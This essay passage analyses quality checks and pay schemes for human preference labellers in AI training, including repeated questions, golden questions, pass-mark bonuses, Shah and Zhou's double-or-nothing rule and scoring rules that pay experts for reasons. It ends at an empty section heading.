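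Repeating some questions to check a contributor's consistency costs little. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five contributors who each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents an item. Giving each of them 100 repeats adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues also say that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one person's consistency, which seems optimistic. A platform that required matching answers on 15 of 20 repeats would pass only 2% of people who flip a coin for every answer, but it would also pass 95% of people who skip a fifth of their work.

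### How steady careful people are

The case for repeated questions depends on δ being small, and the evidence on that is mixed. Liu and colleagues set δ at 0.02 in their main economic simulations and tried values up to 0.2. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. If they read carefully both times, δ was 0.64.

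At that value, it would take about 1,900 repeated questions to catch someone who skips a fifth of the pairs, more than the 1,250 expert reviews needed for research reports. The tasks differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but it does show that repeated questions don't always require fewer checks than expert review. The 68% may also slightly understate participants' consistency, because they could answer "about the same", and someone who moved from a slight preference to a tie would count as inconsistent.

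Other judgments are more consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a study in which people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original, even though different people agreed only moderately. Judging similarity may be easier than deciding which answer is better. A platform should therefore measure δ on its own task, using people it has good reason to trust, before it penalizes anyone for inconsistency.

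Wu's experiment suggests that people remember these choices poorly, so contributors may be less likely to repeat an earlier answer from memory without reading the question. On some trials, Wu secretly showed participants the answer they had rejected, said it was the one they had picked, and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to detect the swap in 91% of 200 trials, though some may have noticed and said nothing, and Wu found that a few justifications fitted the original choice better. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and using a different session where possible.

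### Contributors who are consistently wrong

A lazy contributor has easier options than answering at random, though the coin flip is a convenient model of carelessness. Someone who always picks the longer answer can skip the reading and still choose the same answer every time a question is repeated. Always picking the answer on the left works too, unless the platform reverses the order the second time, which makes the contributor choose a different answer on every repeat. Platforms should always reverse the order because it takes no extra effort, but this doesn't catch people who pick by length.

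Real spammers seem to behave this way. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) examines two datasets in which quality checks had already identified the spammers, 19 of 123 contributors in one and 40 of 207 in the other. Most of the spammers' answers looked statistically like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, so their answers were less random than those of honest contributors. Two datasets is a small sample, but Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 and found that the information needed from the others had been lost or never published.

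The table applies both checks to several kinds of contributor, with c at 0.2 and δ at 0.1.

| Contributor | Agrees with the expert | Agrees with own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every pair | 60% | 95% |
| Flips a coin on a fifth of pairs | 58% | 86% |
| Flips a coin on every pair | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | as often as the expert prefers the longer answer | 100% |
| Reads every pair and picks the worse answer | 40% | 95% |
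| Reads every pair and picks the worse answer on one topic (5% of pairs) | 59% | 95% |

Expert review may not catch contributors who always pick the longer answer. If the expert prefers the longer answer 60% of the time, these contributors will agree with the expert 60% of the time, and so will look the same as contributors who read everything and agree equally often. This is quite possible, given how much of the lawyers' success in JudgmentBench was associated with length. To catch them, the expert would have to review pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

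A hostile contributor who reads carefully and then picks the worse answer passes the repeat check as easily as an honest one. Expert review would need only about 65 labels to tell the two apart. But a hostile contributor who knows about the reviews can answer honestly on every topic except one. If that topic makes up 5% of the pairs, agreement with the expert falls by only one percentage point, and detecting the drop would take reviews of about 26,000 randomly chosen labels. Reviewing more labels on sensitive topics would help if the platform can guess which topics an attacker cares about.

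### Noise, or people with uncertain views

Consistency checks can also penalize honest contributors. Someone who guesses on a fifth of the pairs without reading them, but answers the rest consistently, gives matching answers 90% of the time. So does someone who reads every pair but is torn, with δ = 0.2. Repeated questions measure only the product of η and 1 − δ, so a rule based on them that penalizes the first person will also penalize the second.

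Ghafouri and colleagues argue that much human feedback doesn't reflect a stable preference. They distinguish four sources of a label: the contributor may have no opinion but answer anyway, form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out, misunderstand the task, or have a genuine preference. They would exclude labels from people with no opinion, but for opinions formed on the spot they would improve the question instead.

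Some of the researchers' examples are hard to explain as considered judgment. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0. But these are selected cases. In PRISM, one of the two datasets in the study, the researchers found 136 pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. Only 44 of those pairs involved exactly the same answer from the same model.

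Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built the other dataset, *PluriHarms*, by having 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave scores 13.2 points higher on average. If inconsistency were just noise, removing the inconsistent raters should not have moved the average so far in one direction.

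The 18.6% should be interpreted with care. In the detailed simulation, which drew five raters at a time, 17 verdicts (11% of the prompts) flipped when the researchers kept only the more consistent half of the raters. Another 11 flipped when they kept only the less consistent half. The headline figure may be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. Keeping a random half of the raters would also flip some verdicts, especially here, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts. Verdicts on ordinary prompts would probably flip less often.

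A deeper problem with this result is how it measures inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, compared with random groups of that person's scores. But no one rated the same prompt twice, and Li and colleagues had designed the prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful. Someone who reads three prompts about self-harm closely might score them 10, 50 and 90, while someone who reacts to the subject alone might score them 85, 90 and 95. By this measure the second person is more consistent and also gives higher scores, which could explain at least part of the link between consistency and severity.

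The filter probably removes some noise, but it also removes people who take a more permissive view or draw finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, which is some reassurance that the filter doesn't exclude a recognizable group. They also found that raters ranged continuously from good to bad, so any cutoff is arbitrary. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters by consistency would produce a better reward model. Fleisig and colleagues tested filters that compare contributors with one another and found that removing fewer than 5% of people worked best. Removing more moved the average label away from that of the genuine contributors.

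A better test would repeat exactly the same items and include both clear and close ones. A person who isn't reading will be inconsistent on both, while a careful person with uncertain views should be consistent on the clear ones. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed some sign of this pattern. When they had called one answer "much" better, they chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. With only 75 repeats from ten people, that difference could be due to chance.

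## Bonuses tied to hidden test questions

A check changes how people work only if the result has consequences for them. The obvious arrangement is base pay for everyone and a bonus for those who pass. Liu and colleagues analysed this arrangement for any check that careful people pass more often, such as repeated questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tied the bonus to golden questions, which have known answers and are hidden among the ordinary ones. The two teams overlap and use essentially the same model.

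### What the platform loses when it can't see effort

The platform announces its terms, the contributor chooses a commitment rate η, and the platform then checks n items and pays accordingly. A contributor who receives w dollars gets

G(w) − E(η)

where G(w) is how much they value the money and E(η) is the cost of their effort. The platform gets μ(η) − w, where μ(η) is what labels of that quality are worth to it. Under the participation constraint, the contributor must expect at least U₀, the value of their alternatives.

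As a benchmark, suppose the platform could see η. It would ask for a particular level of care and pay a fixed wage just high enough that G(w) = E(η) + U₀. With the functions in Liu and colleagues' main simulation, the best level is reading about 94% of the pairs, for a wage of about 37% of what the work is worth.

When the platform can't observe effort, moral hazard rules out a fixed wage, so pay has to depend on the checks, whose results are partly luck. Most people dislike risky income, so the platform has to pay them extra to accept it. That extra pay accounts for most of the platform's loss relative to the benchmark and is roughly proportional to the variance of the contributor's pay. Both papers analyze how quickly the loss shrinks as the platform checks more items.

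### Why effort drifts towards the pass mark

Suppose a contributor gets $100 on top of her weekly base pay if she answers at least 90% of the golden questions correctly. She is right whenever she reads the question and half the time when she guesses, so reading 80% of the pairs would give her an average score of exactly 90%. Reading everything would take effort that she values at $50. This value rises with the square of the share she reads, so reading half would take $12.50 worth of effort. For simplicity, assume she only wants the highest expected gain.

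With 100 golden questions, her best choice is to read about 90% of the pairs, and she then misses the bonus a little over 1% of the time. With 400 golden questions, she would miss the bonus about once in 70,000 weeks if she still read 90%. That is more care than she needs, so her best choice falls to just over 86%, and she misses the bonus 0.7% of the time.

This is why adding checks helps less than one would expect from ordinary statistics. If a contributor's effort stayed fixed above the pass mark, her chance of failing would fall exponentially with n, but a contributor who can adjust her effort gives up most of that reduction by working less.

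The rate follows from her choice. Let x be the distance between her expected score and the pass mark, measured in standard errors, and let φ(x) be the height of the normal bell curve at that distance. Extra effort raises her chance of the bonus by an amount proportional to √n · φ(x), so, leaving out constants, she stops adding effort when

bonus × √n × φ(x) = marginal cost of effort

The marginal cost hardly changes as n grows, so φ(x) has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Because the bell curve falls so steeply, x only needs to grow like √(log n) for that to happen. Her chance of failing is about φ(x)/x, which is therefore proportional to

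1/√(n log n)

The platform's loss shrinks at the same rate even if the platform raises the pass mark to keep her effort at the level it wants, because she still leaves herself only a thin margin. Liu and colleagues proved this for checks with a yes-or-no result, and showed that no other pass-or-fail rule shrinks the loss faster than a simple pass mark. Liu, Cai and colleagues extended the rate to a much wider class of quality scores, using the fact that averages of many results approach a bell curve.

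### Paying for each correct answer

The alternative is a linear contract, under which pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. The variance of an average over n results falls as 1/n, and so does the platform's loss. Liu and colleagues also proved that no contract can improve on this rate.

Up to constants, going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss from 0.047 to 0.020 under a pass-or-fail contract, and from 0.010 to 0.0025 under a linear one. The constants differ between the two contracts, so these figures show how much each improves with more checking, but not which is better at 100 checks. A platform using 100 checks would need 1,000 checks to cut its loss to a tenth under a linear contract, and about 5,400 under a pass-or-fail one.

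In the example with 100 golden questions, paying about $1.80 for each correct answer would also lead the contributor to read 90% of the pairs. The standard deviation of her pay would be $4, compared with $12 under the bonus. With 400 golden questions, she reads 86% of the pairs under the bonus. Paying per correct answer at a rate that leads her to read the same share would give a standard deviation of about $2, compared with about $9 under the bonus.

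Under the linear contract, however, someone who flips a coin on every pair would get half of the golden questions right and collect about $90. The contract would also cost the platform about $170 on average instead of $99. To spend the same amount, the platform would have to cut base pay by about $72, which may be impossible where base pay is low.

Liu, Cai and colleagues also point out that a linear contract gives the platform less control over how much effort people make. Suppose reading every pair costs the contributor $100 instead of $50. Under the linear contract, she would read 45% of the pairs instead of 90%. Under the bonus, she would still read 88%, because reading much less would probably lose her the whole $100. A platform that doesn't know how hard its contributors find the work might well prefer a bonus for that reason. But if the cost rises above about $125, the bonus is no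 longer worth pursuing and she stops reading. The linear contract would still get her to read about a third of the pairs.

These results depend on three assumptions about contributors:

- They dislike risk. If they cared only about average pay, a linear contract would reach the benchmark with a single check. In the example, that would mean staking about $180 on one question, which few people would accept.
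- Each further bit of care costs at least as much as the last. Without this assumption, a small change in pay could move someone from reading almost everything to reading almost nothing, even under a linear contract.
- They can choose any level of effort. Liu and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Frick and colleagues, in which people choose from a short list of levels. If the contributor could read only 90% of the pairs or 60%, she couldn't trim her effort slightly, so the platform could set the pass mark between the two and its loss would fall exponentially.

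The last assumption seems right for labelling, because people can always skim one more pair and so aren't limited to a few fixed levels of care.

### What makes a good golden question

Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria from the model. A golden question should have a nearly certain answer and look like the ordinary questions.

A golden question is more informative when careful readers are more likely to give its recorded answer. If a share p of them would give that answer, the contributor's chance of answering correctly is (1 + cη)/2, with c = 2p − 1. This formula has the same form as those for expert review and repeated questions, so the same measure of information applies. For a contributor who reads 90% of the pairs, a golden question that 99% of careful readers get right is worth about 105 of the expert reviews in the earlier example with 72–28 splits, or nearly two repeated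 questions. If 90% of careful readers get it right, it is worth less than a third as much, and at 70%, about 4% as much.

Golden questions with uncertain answers are also unfair to careful people. A careful reader with a 99% chance of getting each question right has an 82% chance of getting 20 right in a row. If the chance per question drops to 90%, the chance of getting all 20 right drops to 12%.

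The golden questions have to look ordinary so that contributors can't spot them and answer only those carefully. Appen, a data company, also advises customers to spread the right answers to test questions evenly across the options, so that no one can do well by always choosing the most common one.

To find suitable questions cheaply, Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model. It estimates the probability P that people prefer one answer to the other, and scores each pair's certainty as

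2 × |P − ½|

which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for complete certainty. The platform takes the pairs with the highest scores as candidates, and human experts can then remove bad ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred.

The researchers tested the method on six preference datasets with a reward model called Skywork. In the tenth of pairs where Skywork's confidence was highest, its choice matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on most of the datasets. Two other reward models showed a similar pattern. These results are encouraging, but some of the data preparation made the test easier. In one dataset, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer and counted the safe one as preferred, and in another they left out ties. The preferences in a third, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4's ratings, so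 a match there shows agreement between two models. If some of the mismatches are real disagreements between careful people, 90% is also too low for a strict test, as the example of 20 questions in a row shows.

A more serious problem is that the reward model supplies both the test questions and the answers counted as correct. If it learned from earlier contributors to favour long responses, some of the choices it is most certain about will be long, bad responses. The bonus on those questions will go to people who always pick the longer response instead of people who read both carefully. The platform will then train its next reward model on labels from people who were paid to repeat the current model's mistakes.

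Expert filtering should catch many of these mistakes, especially if the experts answer before they see the model's choice. But experts can only remove questions from the list. They can't add pairs where the right answer is clear to a person but the reward model is unsure or wrong, because the selection rule excludes those pairs. A platform would have to look for them separately.

The two criteria also conflict, because the most certain pairs in a dataset are by definition not typical. Someone who only glances at each pair may notice that one answer explains how to smuggle weapons and the other doesn't, but still guess whenever the difference is subtle. Passing such golden questions is good evidence that someone looked at the answers, but weaker evidence that they read them closely.

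### The Prolific experiment

Liu, Cai and colleagues then compared their golden questions with the attention checks common in surveys, which include an instruction to select a particular option. They recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website for hiring study participants, and asked each of them to choose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were checks. For 45 people, the checks were golden questions that the researchers had selected using the reward model. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that identified each as an attention check and gave the answer to select for the bonus. Anyone who got both checks right would earn a bonus worth half their base pay, and the researchers warned everyone in the task description that the checks looked similar to the other questions.

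The researchers measured quality by accuracy on the other seven pairs, which they had chosen to have fairly clear answers.

| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gap between better and worse contributors was four points larger for the golden questions. The theory predicts this, but the experiment is too small to establish it. Each person answered only seven ordinary questions, so a single answer moves their score by 14 points. Even if each group of 45 had split evenly between people who passed and people who failed, chance would typically move the difference between the two gaps by about five points. With only two checks, someone who answers by flipping a coin also passes a quarter of the time.

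The experiment also doesn't measure whether the bonus made anyone more careful. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that the larger gap reflects a stronger influence on behaviour, but they offered the same bonus to everyone. The gap could equally arise if careful people pass the checks and careless people fail them, even if the bonus has no effect on how they work. To measure the bonus's effect, they would have needed a third group with the same questions and no bonus.

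### Whether bonuses improve the work

Older experiments on other tasks did include such a group. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 50 cents to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling errors. Some could also earn a $1 bonus for finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers found. Those offered the bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than people without one. Guaranteeing everyone the extra dollar worked as well but cost $1.50 per person instead of $0.97.

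The unconditional dollar may have worked because people already feared that the requester would refuse to pay for poor work. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed the base pay to anyone who found a single error, people who had no chance of a bonus found 1.5 fewer errors. So a platform that can withhold pay already has a kind of pass-or-fail contract, and contributors have to guess the pass mark.

The pass mark mattered little between 25% and 75%, but a pass mark of 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up. The size of the bonus mattered more. A five-cent bonus had little or no effect, and across the amounts tested, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more errors found.

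A comparison by Ho and colleagues fits the idea that people aim for the pass mark. They told one group to find at least five errors in an article, and another to find at least 25% of the errors that others found. The article had 20 errors, so the targets were almost the same, but the second group found 1.9 more. People who don't know exactly where the pass mark is may leave themselves a wider margin, which is a reason for a platform to keep it vague. However, the first group didn't stop reading any earlier, so they weren't simply quitting once they had found five errors.

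Bonuses also improved people's work on a task that involved finding differences between pictures. They had no clear effect on transcribing handwriting, where most people were already about 95% accurate, or on transcribing heavily accented speech. In both transcription tasks, people who spent more time did no better. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms run a small trial at fixed pay before introducing a bonus. If the people who take more time don't produce better work, a bonus probably won't help.

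Checking facts in a chatbot's answers is closer to the work that AI laboratories need. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) offered people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. The study used items that an AI fact-checker had found difficult. Average accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the items that the AI got wrong, which were also harder for people, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was barely statistically significant. The bonus did not improve accuracy among people who had help from an AI assistant.

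The 80% pass mark may have been part of the problem. Someone with average accuracy who rated 25 items, roughly an hour's work in an earlier round of the study, would have had about a one in eight chance of reaching it. Stopping after six ratings would have raised that to more than one in three, because luck affects small samples more. A bonus like this can reward people for doing less work, and scoring a fixed number of items would avoid that.

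A bonus also depends on a person responding to it. If someone pastes in a chatbot's answers unread, the bonus won't make those answers more accurate. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports that promising money to 23 language models did not change their accuracy.

### When contributors recognise the golden questions

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, showed that workers who share information can work out which questions are probably golden. They can do this because the platform has few golden questions and must show the same ones to many people. The paper's detection system, tested on data from a commercial crowdsourcing platform, still worked when the platform randomised the questions or generated them by program in various ways.

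A small set of golden questions is exposed because each one appears far more often than an ordinary question. Suppose 1,000 contributors each answer 20 golden questions drawn from a set of 100. Each golden question then appears about 200 times, while an ordinary pair that needs three labels appears three times. The platform would need about 6,700 golden questions to make each one appear no more often than an ordinary pair.

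Selection by reward model helps most here. The tenth of 100,000 pairs that the model is most certain about supplies 10,000 candidates. Having an expert confirm 6,700 of them would cost about $27 per contributor at $4 a comparison, the rate for the data-company lawyers in JudgmentBench. That is affordable for a week of skilled work, but not for a ten-minute task. Keeping the same contributors for longer also helps, because testing every newcomer uses up golden questions faster.

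Workers' ability to recognize the test questions may do less damage than the theory implies. In a later version of the study, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco and colleagues gave workers a tool that marked the likely golden questions. The workers spent more time on the marked questions but didn't neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose, perhaps because they worried less about hidden tests. But they had only just received the tool, and people who used it every day might learn to rely on it.

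A platform can also tell people which questions are golden, at least for some of them, and give feedback on the answers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports that these open tests maintained the quality of work such as marking objects in images. Testing people both at the start and at regular intervals worked better than doing either alone, and warnings and bonuses improved the results further. Feedback on an image can show people an object they missed, but feedback on a preference label tells them which answer the platform prefers, so it is suitable only when contributors are meant to apply the designers' judgement.

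## Paying people to skip what they do not know and to explain what they do

Even careful people don't know the answer to every question, and a bonus for correct answers encourages them to guess. Adding an "I'm not sure" button helps only if people who don't know the answer expect to earn more by pressing it than by guessing. Shah and Zhou (2014) worked out such a pay rule in *Double or Nothing*.

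### Double or nothing

The platform chooses a confidence threshold, T, and wants people to skip any question if their confidence in their answer is below T. Pay starts at a base amount. For each golden question, the platform multiplies the pay by 1/T if the answer is correct, by 1 if the contributor skipped, and by 0 if the answer is wrong. In one of Shah and Zhou's examples, T is 0.5 and there are three golden questions. The reward starts at 10 cents, doubles with each correct answer to a maximum of 80 cents, and falls to zero if any answer is wrong.

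Suppose a contributor thinks an answer has probability p of being right. Giving it multiplies the expected reward by

p × 1/T + (1 − p) × 0 = p/T

Skipping multiplies the reward by 1, so answering is worthwhile only if p is greater than T. If T is 0.5, someone who is 80% confident answers, because answering multiplies their expected reward by 1.6. Someone who is 40% confident skips, because answering would multiply it by 0.8. Contributors don't need to know which questions are golden, because answers to the others don't affect pay. The argument assumes that a contributor's errors on different questions are independent.

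A threshold of 0.5 can make people skip a question with many options, such as ten breeds of dog, because they may be only 40% sure of their best answer. With two options, a person's best guess is always at least 50% likely to be right, so that threshold would never make anyone skip. For preference labels, a platform would need a higher threshold, such as 0.75, at which each correct answer raises the reward by a third.

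The table shows the average bonus at that threshold, with a maximum of $10 and five golden questions. It also shows an additive rule that pays $2 for a correct answer, $1.50 for a skip and nothing for a wrong answer. Under both rules, people earn more on average by skipping when they are less than 75% confident.

| Contributor | Multiplying rule | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything, always right | $10.00 | $10.00 |
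| Answers everything, right 95% of the time | $7.74 | $9.50 |
| Skips everything | $2.37 | $7.50 |
| Flips a coin on every question | $0.31 | $5.00 |

Shah and Zhou proved that this rule pays people who guess at random less than any other incentive-compatible rule with the same maximum payment. They also proved that a platform has to pay something to people who skip every question, because otherwise someone who knew none of the answers would do better to guess.

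### Why no other rule will do

The additive rule shows that more than one rule can be incentive-compatible. Shah and Zhou add a "no-free-lunch" condition, which requires that a contributor who attempts some golden questions and answers all of those incorrectly receive the minimum pay. Their multiplying rule is the only incentive-compatible one that meets this condition.

The proof starts with a contributor whose confidence is exactly T. This person must be indifferent between answering and skipping, whatever happens on the other golden questions, so

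T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

Take two golden questions and a minimum pay of zero. Someone who gets the first wrong and skips the second has answered nothing correctly, so the condition sets their pay at zero. Now apply the equation to the second question, with the first still wrong. The right-hand side is zero and pay can't be negative, so pay must also be zero if the second answer is right. Repeating the step for more questions shows that a single wrong answer always wipes out the reward. The equation then reduces to

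pay if right = (pay if skipped)/T

which is the multiplying rule.

The condition that Shah and Zhou call mild applies to spammers, but also to someone who honestly skips four golden questions and gets the fifth wrong. The additive rule would pay that person $6. A platform that considers this payment reasonable need not accept the condition or the harsh rule that follows from it.

### The Mechanical Turk experiments

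Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2013, using nine tasks that included recognising the Golden Gate Bridge, naming dog breeds and transcribing blurry text. For each task, 35 people worked under each of three pay rules. Under the first, people had no skip button and earned a fixed amount per correct golden question. The second was the multiplying rule, and under the third people also reported how sure they were.

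According to slides for *Double or Nothing*, the error rate with the multiplying rule fell by 75% on the bridge task, 60% on the dog task and 50% on a transcription task. People marked 20% to 25% of the questions "I don't know". The cost was about the same as without the skip button, or lower.

People could lower their error rate on attempted questions just by skipping the hard ones, and skipping leaves the platform with fewer labels. Shah and Zhou therefore also compared majority votes among 3 to 11 people on the five multiple-choice tasks. The votes were usually more accurate under the multiplying rule, which in many cases at least halved the error rate.

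The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the pay rule, because the comparison group had neither the rule nor the skip button. A group with a skip button and additive pay would have separated their effects. The stakes were also tiny. In the bridge task, the bonus started at 5.9 cents and could reach about 20 cents. Shah and Zhou doubt that people fully understand a rule they use for only a few tasks, and they don't expect moderate changes in the amounts to matter much. The results are good evidence for offering a skip button with a warning against guessing, but weaker evidence for this particular formula.

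### One slip, cautious people and matters of taste

The most obvious objection is that an honest person loses the whole bonus after one mistake. Someone who is right 95% of the time and answers everything will lose it 23% of the time with five golden questions and 64% of the time with 20. Adding those questions also makes this person's pay less steady, raising its standard deviation from 54% of average pay to 134%. Shah and Zhou suggest instead that more golden questions make pay steadier, which is true under a linear contract. A mistake in the platform's answers would also lose an honest person the bonus, so the nearly certain answers that Liu, Cai and colleagues describe are even more important for golden questions here than under an ordinary bonus.

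Shah and Zhou reply that each task takes minutes and pays cents, so people who do dozens a day soon earn close to the average. That is reasonable for Mechanical Turk, but not for a lawyer whose bonus depends on a week's work. The platform could instead divide the week into four batches with five golden questions each. One mistake would then cost a quarter of the bonus, and someone who answered by flipping a coin would still collect only about 3% of it on average.

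Letting people say how sure they are also softens the penalty. In the bridge task, a correct answer marked "absolutely sure" raised the bonus by 50%, and a wrong one reduced it to zero. For "moderately sure", a correct answer raised it by 40% and a wrong one halved it. Under these rules, "moderately sure" gives the highest expected bonus to anyone between about 56% and 83% confident. Someone who is 95% confident can also choose it to avoid the risk of losing the whole bonus, and gives up only about 5% of the expected bonus.

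Cautious contributors skip many questions that the platform wants them to answer. Suppose a contributor values a bonus by its square root, so that $4 is worth only twice as much as $1. With T at 0.5, this person answers only when more than 71% confident. Shah and Zhou correct for this by making the contributor's valuation of the bonus double with each correct answer, which here means quadrupling the money. But the platform has to know how cautious each person is, because under quadruple or nothing, someone who cares only about average pay would answer when just over 25% confident.

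The rule also assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer, which isn't true of many preference labels. Suppose 70% of careful readers prefer answer A, and the platform records A as correct. A contributor who firmly prefers B, but knows that most people don't, earns most by choosing A if T is 0.5 and by skipping if T is 0.75. The platform doesn't learn in either case that this person prefers B, so the rule would suppress minority views in a survey of opinion.

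An option to express uncertainty is still useful for matters of taste. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research showing that survey results shift dramatically when people can answer "I don't know". But a platform shouldn't discard the skipped pairs. Many will be close calls, and a reward model trained only on clear cases won't learn that some answers are about equally good. Shah and Zhou suggest asking an expert the questions that many people skip, which seems a good use of the expert's expensive time.

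### Paying for reasons

Skips show a platform which questions people don't know the answer to, but the platform still doesn't learn the reasons behind their confident answers. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) designed a way to pay experts for their reasons as well as their probability estimates.

Experts arrive one at a time to forecast a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a piece of code will fail within a month. Each sees all the earlier reports, then gives a probability and, optionally, an explanation. A supervisor reads the report and updates a public forecast. Once the outcome is known, the platform pays each expert under a market scoring rule, an idea from the economist Robin Hanson:

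pay = a × [log(new forecast) − log(previous forecast)]

Here, each forecast is the probability that the supervisor gave to what actually happened, and *a* sets the stakes. Suppose *a* is $100 and an expert moves the supervisor's forecast that the code will fail from 50% to 80%. The expert earns $47 if the code fails and owes $92 if it doesn't. An expert who believes the chance of failure is 80% expects to gain about $19. Exaggerating to persuade the supervisor to say 90% would reduce that to about $15. Repeating what the supervisor already believes earns nothing.

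If a stays the same, the platform's total bill has a limit, however many experts take part. Each expert starts where the previous one finished, so the intermediate terms cancel when the payments are added up. If the first expert starts from 50%, the experts together can earn at most a × log 2, or $69 in this example.

Reasons are valuable when experts' information overlaps. Suppose two doctors, starting from even odds, each report an 80% chance that a dose is dangerous. If they rely on separate studies, their evidence combines to give 94%. If they both read the same study, the right answer is still 80%. Someone who sees only the two numbers can't tell which case applies and has to settle for an estimate in between.

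Srinivasan and colleagues model this with a number ρ (rho), the share of information that any two experts have in common. Without reasons, the best way to combine t reports is to add up the evidence each one implies, measured in log odds, and multiply the total by

1/(1 + (t − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.5, five experts are worth only 1.67 independent ones, and even an unlimited number are worth no more than two. When experts give reasons, each new one can separate new information from what others have already said. Five experts are then worth at least 1.94 independent ones, and more if later experts keep bringing new information. Reasons add nothing if the experts' information overlaps completely or not at all.

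### Getting experts to write them down

The market scoring rule alone would give experts no incentive to explain their reports. A supervisor who trusts the experts will adopt each new probability with or without an explanation, so an expert can skip the explanation and earn the same money. But explanations help later experts, and therefore the supervisor, whom the platform also pays for accurate forecasts. So the supervisor commits in advance to ignoring any report without an explanation.

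Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, given this commitment and large enough stakes, truthful reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by misreporting if everyone else is truthful. The guarantee is weaker for reasons than for probabilities. A doctor who is 80% sure because of a colleague's remark could instead cite a study that supports the same number and earn just as much. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying experts for later improvements in the supervisor's forecast, since only true reasons let later experts recognise which evidence is new.

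Experts may be unwilling to accept the stakes. Suppose an explanation takes $40 worth of work and moves the forecast from 80% to 85%. For the expert to break even on average, a would have to be nearly $4,800. The expert would then earn about $290 if the event happened and owe about $1,370 if it didn't, a loss few contributors could afford. The platform's bill could also exceed a × log 2 if it has to raise the stakes for later experts, who have less to add.

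*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to contribute without this risk. In this version, *a* shrinks as good evidence accumulates, and whoever supplies the evidence collects the difference. If the forecast stands at 50% and someone's evidence reduces *a* from $100 to $90, that person earns $6.93 whatever happens, without changing the forecast. At a forecast of 95%, the same evidence would earn about $2 on average, because less uncertainty is left to resolve. However, Hossain and colleagues treat evidence as free to acquire, so their model does not ensure that the payment covers the work. Neither paper includes an experiment.

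### Questions that never resolve

Both payment methods need an outcome, which many questions of taste never produce. For these questions, Srinivasan and colleagues propose a variant in which the process has a small chance of stopping after each report, and the final forecast is treated as the truth. They argue that later experts would probably correct a misleading explanation before the process ends. This seems plausible when later experts have independent knowledge, but if they all share a mistake, the variant pays people for reinforcing it.

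Hossain and colleagues propose settling the bets with evidence instead. When the bets are about which of two language models is better at a task, contributors submit test questions with answers, and the market closes once it has enough. Each model's chance of winning a random draw then depends on the share of questions it gets right, and the result of the draw settles the bets.

The draw limits how much anyone can gain by holding back unfavourable questions, but it also makes the result very noisy. Suppose one contributor holds 5% of the evidence, and the platform wants withholding it to change that contributor's probabilities for the two results by no more than 0.05 in total. With the setting Hossain and colleagues' proof requires, a model that answers 70% of the questions correctly would win only 55% of draws against one that answers 50%. They point out that the platform can ignore the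 draw and read the scores directly, but contributors who bet on the better model would still face odds close to a coin flip.

Someone also has to check the evidence, because a false test question could change the result. Hossain and colleagues use a language model for this rather than paying contributors to check one another's submissions, because a checker who has bet on one model has a reason to approve only the questions that favour it. Contributors can stake money to challenge the language model's decisions, but the same language model decides the challenge, so a contributor who finds a consistent flaw in its judgment could exploit it twice.

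## Scoring contributors against one another

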